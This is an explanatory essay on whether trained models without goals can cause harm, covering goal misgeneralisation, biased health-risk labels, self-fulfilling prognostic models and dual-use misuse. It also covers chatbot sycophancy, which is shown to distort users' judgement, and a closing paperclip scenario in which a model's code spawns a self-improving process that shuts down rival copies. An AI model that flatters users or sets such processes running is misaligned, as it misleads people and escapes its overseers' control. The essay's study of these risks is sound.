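# Can a learned function without agency cause harm? Trained models and goal-directed agents

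## What is a learned function, and what would make it an agent?

A learned function is a mapping from inputs to outputs whose parameters come from training on examples. Image classifiers, speech recognisers, recommendation systems and chatbots are all built around learned functions, mostly neural networks. An agent, in the sense common in writing on AI risk, is a system that selects its outputs for their effects on the world, to achieve some goal. Many of the best-known arguments about dangerous AI concern agents that make plans, gather resources and resist shutdown because doing so helps them achieve their goals.

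A neural network could be both a function and an agent. A common argument against this is that a network is a curve fitted to data, and a curve does not want anything. Zack M. Davis (2024) gives a playful version of this argument in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, renaming much of the vocabulary of machine learning to remove the suggestion of a small animal inside the computer. Davis guesses that if dangerous agents come, it will be because people built them on purpose with learned functions as parts, and not because a fitted curve turned out to contain one. But Davis concedes that functions are general enough that a fitted one could implement an agent.

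### Fitting a function to examples

*Linear Regression*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, includes a fit small enough to do by hand. The three examples have inputs 0, 1 and 2 and desired outputs 1, 1 and 0. The function is a straight line, so it has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. No straight line passes through all three points, so fitting requires a number, called the loss, that measures how far off a given line is. A common loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. The line with the smallest loss has intercept 7/6 and slope −1/2. It misses the three points by 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6, and its loss is 1/36.

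For a line, algebra gives this answer directly. For larger functions no such formula exists, so people use gradient descent. They work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the intercept and slope both start at 0, the line predicts 0 everywhere and the loss is 1/3. A small increase in the intercept lowers the loss at a rate of 2/3, and a small increase in the slope lowers it at a rate of 1/3. Moving each parameter by 0.3 times its rate gives an intercept of 0.2 and a slope of 0.1, and the loss drops to 0.215. The slope has increased, although the best slope is negative. Training repeats this step many times, and later steps lower the slope once the intercept has grown.

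The result depends on the examples and the choice of loss. In another of the textbook's cases, twenty points lie on the line y = 2x, except that a typing error has turned one output into 10,000. Squared error then gives a slope of 22.88, while a loss that averages the absolute errors gives 2.00. After training, only an intercept and a slope remain. Davis points out that a line fitted by squared error does not contain a representation of squared-error minimisation, so it would be a mistake to assume that a trained function is trying to make its loss small.

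The line fitted to the three points gives −1/3 for an input of 3. We can't tell from the examples whether that is right, but it makes no sense if the outputs are prices. Generalisation is how a learned function behaves on inputs that were not in its training data, and most disputes about learned functions and agents eventually depend on it.

A neural network is a larger function of the same kind. A single artificial neuron, without a nonlinear step, computes the same weighted sum as a linear model. A network computes many weighted sums at once, passes each through a simple nonlinear step, and feeds the results to the next layer as inputs. A popular nonlinear step replaces negative numbers by zero, and a network that uses it is still made of straight pieces that meet at kinks, but in many more dimensions. Gradient descent fits the network in the same way as the line, usually on small random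 batches of examples. When the parameters slightly outnumber the examples, the network reproduces the examples and gives rubbish elsewhere, as one would expect. Davis recounts that generalisation improves in much larger networks, which surprised the field.

A language model is a neural network that takes text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. To write a reply, a computer picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and calls the function again.

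Unlike the methods above, reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to supply the desired outputs. The system acts and receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. One older method, Q-learning, kept a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. A table fails for a game like Pong, because the exact positions and speeds of the ball and paddles almost never recur. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar values to similar situations. So reinforcement learning also fits a function, but the data come from the system's own actions, and the training signal measures how those actions turned out.

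The same method works on language models. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the usual formulation, in which the situation is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero for every token except the last, which earns a score for the whole response. The language model is called a "policy" in this formulation, but the name does not reflect any change to the network.

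### Every policy is a function

A policy is a function from what a system has observed to what it does next. The standard textbook definition of an agent is broad. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. An "agent function" describes the agent's behaviour completely by giving an action for every possible history of observations (or probabilities of actions, if the agent acts partly at random). Even a pocket calculator could count as an agent that displays 4 when somebody types in 2 + 2, though Russell and Norvig admit that this hardly helps anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

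It follows that every agent, including a chess player or a burglar, has a function that describes it. So the fact that a chatbot is a function from text to text doesn't settle whether it is an agent, and "function or agent?" is a badly formed question because the two descriptions don't exclude each other.

Different programs can implement the same function. Russell and Norvig separate the agent function, a mathematical object, from the agent program that implements it. The crudest program looks up the action for each history in a table. For chess the table would need at least 10^150 entries, and for an hour of driving with a single camera more than 10^250,000,000,000. The observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Yet such a table, if anyone could build it, would do exactly what its designer wanted. Russell and Norvig see the challenge for AI as getting the behaviour "from a smallish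 program rather than from a vast table", much as a five-line program for Newton's method replaced the printed tables of square roots engineers once used.

Some of the smallish programs follow reflex rules. A reflex driver brakes when the brake lights of the car in front come on. A goal-based driver uses a model of how the world works to predict that the car in front will slow down, and finds that braking is the only action that avoids a collision. On a dry road the two may brake at the same moments. When it starts to rain, the goal-based driver can update its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes with it, whereas a programmer would have to rewrite many of the reflex driver's rules. The reflex driver's rules for turning also work for only one destination.

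The goal-based driver is planning. Planning means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action, predicting their results and comparing them. Predicting results requires a world model, an internal representation that can be used to work out the effects of actions.

### Four questions in one word

Someone who asks whether a trained model is an agent may want to know what people use its outputs for, how it computes them, what training selected them for, or whether the system runs in a loop with the world. A model can qualify as an agent on one of these questions but not on another.

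For example, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to evaluate chess moves. They first used Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine that searches through sequences of future moves, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million human games. They then fitted the networks to these 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network had 270 million parameters.

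A commentator could read out the network's estimates to tell an audience who is ahead. Ruoss and colleagues instead used the same network, with the same parameters, to get an estimate for every legal move, and played the move with the highest one. Whether the estimates are only reported or used to choose moves can matter more for the question of harm than anything inside the network.

*Computation.* Stockfish searches through possible moves. The network passes the position and a candidate move through 16 layers and returns a number, with no explicit search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal structure. An optimiser must search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but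 it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A trained network might run such a search in its layers even if the programmers' code contains no search. The paper calls a model of this kind a mesa-optimiser.

*Selection in training.* Training selected the chess network for how closely it matched Stockfish's estimates. The network played no games during training, so none of the adjustments to its parameters came from a win or a loss. AlphaZero, another chess program, learned from the results of games against itself. Still, Stockfish estimates the chance of winning, so the moves the chess network rates highest tend to win even though nobody trained it on winning. A function can therefore be selected for its effects indirectly, through its training examples.

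A network playing a game runs in a loop, because each move changes the position it receives next. A camera system that inspects parts on a conveyor belt does not, because its output for one part doesn't affect which part comes next. A language model writing a reply runs in a loop because the text it has written becomes part of its input. If ordinary code connects the model to a web browser, the loop also includes the outside world, since what the model does there can change what it receives next.

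By Russell and Norvig's definition, the chess network is an agent as soon as it plays. In the narrower sense, its moves were selected for their effects on the game, but much of that selection happened inside Stockfish before the network existed. A yes or no answer would leave out both which definition is being used and where the selection happened.

### A corridor with five squares

A toy case shows the difference between computing by plan and computing by fitted rule. A corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a mark on the goal square. At each step, a system receives its own position and the mark's, then moves one square left or right. There are four training cases, one for each square from 1 to 4 that the system can stand on. The mark is on square 5 in all of them, so the correct move is always to the right.

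A planner simulates both possible courses, walking left and walking right, in its model of the corridor. It follows each one until it reaches the mark or a wall, then picks the course that reaches the mark in fewer steps.

We can fit a function to the same four cases by writing right as +1 and left as −1, setting the output to a × position + b × goal + c, and reading any positive output as "right". Gradient descent on squared error, with all three parameters starting at zero, ends at a = 0, b = 5/26 and c = 1/26. The correct answer never varies with position, so a must be 0, and a perfect fit then needs 5b + c = 1. The goal is 5 in every training case, so each step changes b by five times as much as c. Since both start at zero, b always equals 5c, and only these values of b and c meet both conditions. With them, the output is positive wherever the mark stands. The learned rule is therefore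 "go right", and more training on the same cases would not change it because the loss is already zero.

On those four cases nobody could tell the planner from the rule by watching the moves. Put the mark on square 2 and start from square 4, and the planner goes left while the rule goes right and ends up against the wall. The complete list of correct moves has 20 entries, 5 positions times 4 other squares for the goal:

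| Position | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | left | – | right | right | right |
| 3 | left | left | – | right | right |
| 4 | left | left | left | – | right |
| 5 | left | left | left | left | – |

Training covered only the last column. Of the sixteen remaining cases, "go right" is correct in six, by luck, and wrong in ten.

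A system could also store this table and look up its moves. It would make the same move as the planner in every case without forming, predicting or comparing anything. (Hubinger and colleagues point out more generally that a model which learns the output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimiser.) The drawback is the table's size. A corridor of 1,000 squares needs 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries, and training has to supply an example for each. The planner's program stays the same size but takes longer to run, because it may have to step through hundreds of squares before it makes a move.

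A compact program can get all the cases right without planning. In the corridor, the rule "Go right if the mark's number is larger than your own, otherwise left" is correct in all 999,000 cases, fits on one line and predicts nothing. The formula above expresses it with a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0, and training cases with the mark in every position would lead gradient descent to a rule that makes the same moves. To distinguish this rule from the planner, we have to change the corridor itself. Suppose we join the ends into a ring, so that a step left from square 1 leads to square 5. If the mark is on 5, a planner that starts on 1 gets there in one step, provided somebody has updated its model of the corridor. The comparison rule goes right and takes four steps.

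For harder tasks a short rule may not exist. Hubinger and colleagues consider a long and complicated maze. Listing every turn takes many words, while describing a general method for solving any maze takes few, so a training process that favours short descriptions might produce a function that searches, even if it used only one maze. This is plausible, but it depends on a strong preference for short descriptions, and Hubinger and colleagues say it is less clear how far realistic training favours search.

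Fitting and planning can produce identical outputs on the cases that training covered, but they arrive at those outputs in different ways and generalise differently.

### The corridor in practice

Experiments have produced behaviour much like that in the corridor example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it, the player generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. In a later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard player got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and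 lava. After running past a coin, the player kept jumping up and down at the far end of the level.

Here training did select for an effect on the (simulated) world, getting the coin, but the resulting function was still insensitive to where the coin was. The remedy, as the corridor example suggests, is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the player to cope with coins anywhere.

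It is less obvious what to call the failure. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal, and they offer a probabilistic criterion for when that description is justified. But the fitted formula in the corridor also goes right, and nobody would credit it with a goal. The CoinRun player does more, since it jumps over obstacles. We can't tell from the coin results alone whether that makes "it wants to get to the right" a better description than "it has good reflexes and a rightward habit."

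Chess is the opposite case, because the fitted function has to copy a planner over far more positions than any table could hold. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, while Stockfish solved 99.8% at the time limit used to produce the training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training set, so the network cannot have been looking up answers, and it does not appear to search either.

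The copy played well, but in completely won positions it sometimes switched between different ways of winning and ended up with a draw or even a loss. Stockfish counts the moves left to checkmate, but the training data left out that count and recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning. Several moves could therefore look equally good, and the network had no memory of which win it had begun. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. Because the data were partly responsible, the failure does not prove that a fitted function cannot follow a plan. The network's playing strength does not settle the question either, since the 16 layers might carry out something like Stockfish's search or might use shortcuts that usually produce the same moves.

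## How can a prediction do harm when nothing in the system has a goal?

Hospitals, lenders and courts act on the estimates of ordinary fitted functions, and people can lose their health or their freedom as a result. A chess network's estimates are similar, but they do no damage when a commentator reads them out. Harm can happen in at least four ways, none of which requires the function to plan or pursue anything. People may train the function on the wrong quantity. Its prediction may be accurate and still make the predicted outcome worse. Training on people's approval may produce flattery. Or somebody may use the function to do harm on purpose.

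### Predicting the wrong quantity

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

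The function behind the score used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. Its inputs included diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the function's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it predicted. They compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

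The score predicted costs, as its makers had trained it to do, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Likely reasons include difficulty getting to a doctor and distrust of the health system. An accurate forecast of cost therefore had to understate Black patients' need. This function went wrong on ordinary patients, unlike the CoinRun player, which went wrong when the coin moved.

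To isolate the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues fitted three new functions to the same patients in the same way, changing only the label, the quantity a function learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each label. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
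|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three functions predict reasonably well, even for the quantities they were not fitted to, but the share of Black patients almost doubles from the top row to the bottom row. In a separate simulation with the original score, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

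The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues began working unpaid with the manufacturer, hoping to get a better label into a later version of the product.

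The case has since become a standard example of a biased label, and researchers have built tools to catch the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that can find the least biased of the three labels from only 1,024 patient records. Ordinary testing would still miss the problem, according to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), because cost is reliable and well measured and would have passed a conventional validity check. Somebody has to ask separately whether cost is the right thing to predict.

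### An accurate prediction that makes things worse

A model can also do harm when it predicts the right quantity. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It fits a model to its old records to predict who will still be alive in six months, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with good predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them get low estimates. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

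In a hypothetical hospital, 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive with treatment and 20 survive without it. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive either way. The hospital fits its model while treating everyone, so the model predicts 40% survival for the first group and 60% for the second. Because of these predictions, doctors stop treating the first group, and 20 more patients die.

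Hospitals often check such a model with a ranking score called the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who survived a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

While everyone gets treatment, 100 patients survive and 100 die, which makes 10,000 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. In 60 × 60 = 3,600 of them, the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 4,800 pairs, both had the same kind of tumour, so the model ties them, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60. After the change, 80 patients survive and 120 die, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 60 × 80 = 4,800 correctly and ties 4,000, so the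 AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71.

| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors treat slow-growing tumours only |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than before. If the hospital had instead been treating nobody, and then used the model to find and treat the patients at highest risk, survival in the fast-growing group would have risen from 20 to 40 and the AUC would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.60. The hospital might well have withdrawn the model for poor performance, even though using it had saved 20 lives.

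Another common check is calibration, which means that about 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. Calibration fails in the harmful case, because only 20% of the fast-growing group now survive, but it also fails in the beneficial case, because more patients survive than predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, either because doctors treat the same patients as before or because the change in treatment makes no difference. The usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model on newer data. In the invented example, that would lower the estimate for fast-growing tumours to 20%, which is now correct, and give doctors even more reason to withhold treatment.

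The problem is more general than this example. The AUC cannot fall if a treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival and a hospital that used to treat everyone starts treating only patients with good forecasts. This holds however good or bad the original model was, although the proof assumes there are only two kinds of patient. In the preprint, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) also ran simulations with moderate treatment effects, and the AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some of the harmful cases.

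This argument rests on mathematics and a hypothetical hospital. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't document any real patients who died this way, but they point out that doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence against such harm than it would normally be, because a case like this looks like a success on the usual measures.

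The effect can also occur in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that rations ECMO, a scarce form of life support, by excluding patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. Certain transplant patients fall below this threshold, and they do worse without ECMO. If the technology later improves enough to save them, nobody finds out, because none of them receive it. One partial remedy in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) is to refit the model with less weight on outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to a random subset of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

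A prediction whose publication or use changes the outcome it is about is known as a performative prediction. In the tumour example, training finished before anyone used the model, so the deaths played no part in shaping it. (Whether training for accuracy could ever favour a predictor that steers outcomes is a separate question.)

### Learning to please

People call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with them or flatters them too much. The word suggests a motive, so *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly as outputs that affirm users' stated beliefs, whether or not they are correct. The test is to ask a question with and without a wrong answer that the user claims to favour, and count how often the model switches to it.

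A likely source of sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's replies and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more common. If raters like agreement, the chatbot will agree more often. The network needn't contain a goal of being liked, just as a fitted line doesn't contain the loss it was fitted to minimise. This training is more worrying than the tumour model's, though, because it selects outputs for an effect on people, namely their approval. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a review of delusions associated with chatbots, treats this explanation of sycophancy as a hypothesis.

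Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments on users, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

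Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. (An earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) included two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants.) In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger, up to 62% and 28%, when people read a reply about an imagined conflict. Whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to these effects. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back.

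*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how agreement alone can change a sensible person's beliefs by biasing which evidence they see. As a made-up example, suppose a hidden rule produces either only even numbers or any whole numbers, and a user thinks the two equally likely. If the rule generates five numbers and all are even, the odds rise to 32 to 1 in favour of "even only", or about 97%. If a chatbot instead picks examples to fit the user's hunch that the rule is "even only", it will give five even numbers whichever rule is true, so they are not evidence for either. A user who doesn't know how the chatbot picked them will still end up at 97%, even though every number fits the true rule. In an experiment with number sequences, people who used a chatbot in its default state became 5.4 points more confident on average, with wide variation between them.

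There is good evidence on the other side. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then some chatted with an AI before deciding and others decided without one. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they chatted with it than when they decided without it. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% expected the chat to move these people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think people allow for some flattery and still pick up useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic shrank the convergence but did not produce a significant divergence.

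The two results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed people's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. They had no group without AI advice, so they measured only the effect of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured the chatbot's overall effect. In both studies, more flattery kept people closer to their original positions. A sycophantic chatbot may thus be worse than a frank one but still better than none, at least in tasks where there are facts to learn, and a quarrel with a friend may offer fewer of them.

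It isn't clear that users want ever more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed opinions with a deliberately objective chatbot rated it 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.52 points lower for trust than the ordinary version, on five-point scales. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Companies may already have settled near the level of flattery people like best.

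The most serious reports involve people who are already vulnerable, including cases that link sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide. A feedback loop could explain some of these cases, since a chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far and the user's next message depends on those replies. *Technological folie à deux* (2026) reproduces such a loop in a simulation, where paranoia grew on both sides of a conversation that began with a worry about not being invited to lunch. The simulated user was also a language model, so the result supports the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often it happens to people.

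### Use by someone who means harm

A function can also be accurate, well tested and harmless in its intended use, and still help someone who wants to hurt people. Models that help chemists find medicines also need to help them avoid toxic molecules. In a purely computational study, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) showed that such a model could also help someone find toxic molecules. What the model has learned about toxicity is the same in both cases, and the person using it supplies the aim. Specialists call such technology "dual-use", and Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) apply the term more widely to AI models in biology in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*.

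People can still misuse an honest predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would predict what is true without choosing its answers to achieve a goal. The paper's safety argument explicitly does not cover misuse by people. The design does include a guardrail, which estimates how much harm an answer might cause and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. This protects against outsiders who can only send questions, but not against an operator who runs the predictor without the guardrail.

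### Are the people the real agents?

One objection is that the people in all these cases are agents. A manufacturer chose to predict cost, a hospital set the cutoff, and a doctor withheld the radiotherapy. A score has no effect if everyone ignores it. The objection is right about deliberate misuse, where a person supplies the goal and uses the function as a tool.

It explains much less in the other cases, because nobody in them meant to cause harm. The manufacturer wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and predicting cost seemed a reasonable way to do it. The imagined cancer hospital wanted to spare people side effects. To explain why Black patients lost places, or why the wrong patients went without radiotherapy, we have to look at what each function learned to predict and how people used it.

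Putting a person between the function and the decision doesn't help much either. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors received information on every patient above the 55th percentile and could consider enrolling them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the error.

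The objection confuses what caused the harm with who is responsible for it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) roughly defines one thing as a cause of another if setting the first in different ways leads to different probabilities for the second. Swapping the label changes which patients get the highest scores, and in the tumour example a model that predicted the benefit of treatment instead of survival would have kept 20 people alive. By this definition the function is a cause of the harm even though it has no goal, just as a loose roof tile is when it falls on someone.

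Responsibility requires more than causing harm. We normally blame someone only if they could have known what would happen and could have acted otherwise, and a fitted function meets neither condition in any ordinary sense. The responsibility therefore stays with people, but it can be divided among so many that each bears little of it. The manufacturer followed standard industry practice, the hospital bought a respected product and the doctors trusted a validated score. Each of them might have a decent excuse, but the patients would still be harmed. The remedy, a better label, is the same whether or not anyone deserves blame.

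Sycophancy is a harder case for the objection, because the function alters the judgement of the person who is supposed to be in charge. Someone who decides not to apologise after talking to a chatbot has made a decision, but the chatbot helped to shape it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, worry that AI could play a growing part in causing what people do while people still feel in control. They argue that this could happen even with systems that never seek power. They support the claim with conceptual arguments and simulations of simple recommendation systems, so it is better read as a possibility than as a finding.

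### Could harm of this kind become catastrophic?

Trained models reach enough people to do harm on a large scale. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. When so many people depend on similar functions, one bad choice of label can produce errors that all lean the same way, whereas the errors of a thousand doctors with different prejudices would vary.

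Bengio and colleagues restrict their safety argument to harms that would require many coordinated deviations from honest prediction, because they consider such patterns very unlikely to arise by chance. A biased label does produce many similar errors without any coordinator, but each error affects one patient, and the errors don't build on each other as the steps of a plan do. Taking over a power grid requires the right actions in the right order, and it is hard to see how a biased label would produce them.

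Functions without goals also don't resist correction. When the manufacturer tried a new label, most of the measured bias disappeared, and the old function did nothing to prevent the change. Being easy to correct helps only if somebody notices the harm. In the tumour example, the standard measure improved as patients died, and a practice like that could continue for years. The plausible worst case for a wrong label or a self-fulfilling forecast is therefore many deaths or wasted years spread over a large population, none of them striking enough to draw attention. That could be a disaster, though rarely a sudden one, and people could stop it once they understood it.

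A single output can be enough to cause harm, as when a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening and commanders have minutes to respond. A function can also give someone who is trying to cause a catastrophe an ability they lack. In that case the possible damage grows with what the function can do, so better models raise it even if they never acquire goals of their own. With a strong enough search over possible answers, a catastrophe may not even require a malicious user.

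## Can a very good answer be dangerous in itself?

If you ask a neighbour to get your mother out of a burning building, it won't occur to him to do it by blowing the building up. People pursuing a goal discard most of the terrible methods without noticing. Several writers on AI risk argue that the danger begins when a system selects strongly among possible outcomes without this filter, and that it matters little whether it is an agent.

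### The outcome pump

The burning building comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of superhuman AI. He imagines an outcome pump, a device that contains a tiny time machine but has no mind. After an event, the pump may reset time and let events run again, with a probability that depends on the outcome. If the user sets the reset probability to 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the chance that a fair coin ends up tails rises from 50% to 99%.

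The user, who is in a wheelchair and can't enter the building, sets the pump to favour futures in which the mother is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because any shorter description leaves out something that will be lost if the selection is strong enough.

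The pump doesn't plan anything, so the danger must come from the wish and from how strongly the pump selects among futures. To illustrate the effect of selection with invented numbers, suppose that in a million possible futures, firefighters carry the mother out to the pavement in 10,000 and an explosion hurls her far away in 10. If the pump resets until she is outside, firefighters will rescue her 99.9% of the time. Now suppose the pump favours distance so steeply that it keeps one in ten of the futures in which she is far away, one in a million of those in which she is on the pavement, and practically none of the rest. On average, that leaves 1 explosion and 0.01 rescues, so she dies about 99% of the time. Neither wish includes the condition that she be alive, but the omission rarely matters until the pump selects for an extreme outcome.

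The story is about how much a wish has to contain. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to say that it is not about an AI, and that he never meant it to show that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand what people want. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* makes a related argument about choosing a future by inspecting candidates. Some possible futures would look wonderful to us but not be wonderful, and an unlimited search may well find one, so a limited or imperfect search works better.

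### A request for paperclips

Unlike an outcome pump, a machine that suggests plans can be built. In a debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a system that would produce plans for hypothetical situations but never carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but replied that the same system would become a dangerous planner, with no internal change, if someone described the real world to it as the hypothetical situation. Scott Alexander recounts the debate in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2022), and one of Alexander's remarks prompted the pseudonymous writer Veedrac to write *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022).

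Veedrac's essay tells a story about a text-predicting model that has no wants and no memory between calls. In one call, it can do only what a person could do in about ten seconds of thought. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a few lines of code. This program would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all of that code.

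The model can give this answer without caring about paperclips. It only needs to have learned that such programs are possible and effective. The user reads the code and decides not to run it.

Veedrac then considers what would have happened otherwise. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders and sent thousands of emails. In the worst case, one call to the model produces code to fix the poor coordination between the pieces. Later calls improve on that code, store their results in a database and shut down less efficient copies. The growing system pursues paperclips with great skill, although the model at its centre is no cleverer than before.

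The argument behind the story has three premises:

- Training has made the model good at answering a very wide range of requests.
- Some of the most effective answers to an open-ended request set a powerful process going, and a program that pursues the goal by itself is an easy one to reach for.
- Somebody carries the answer out.

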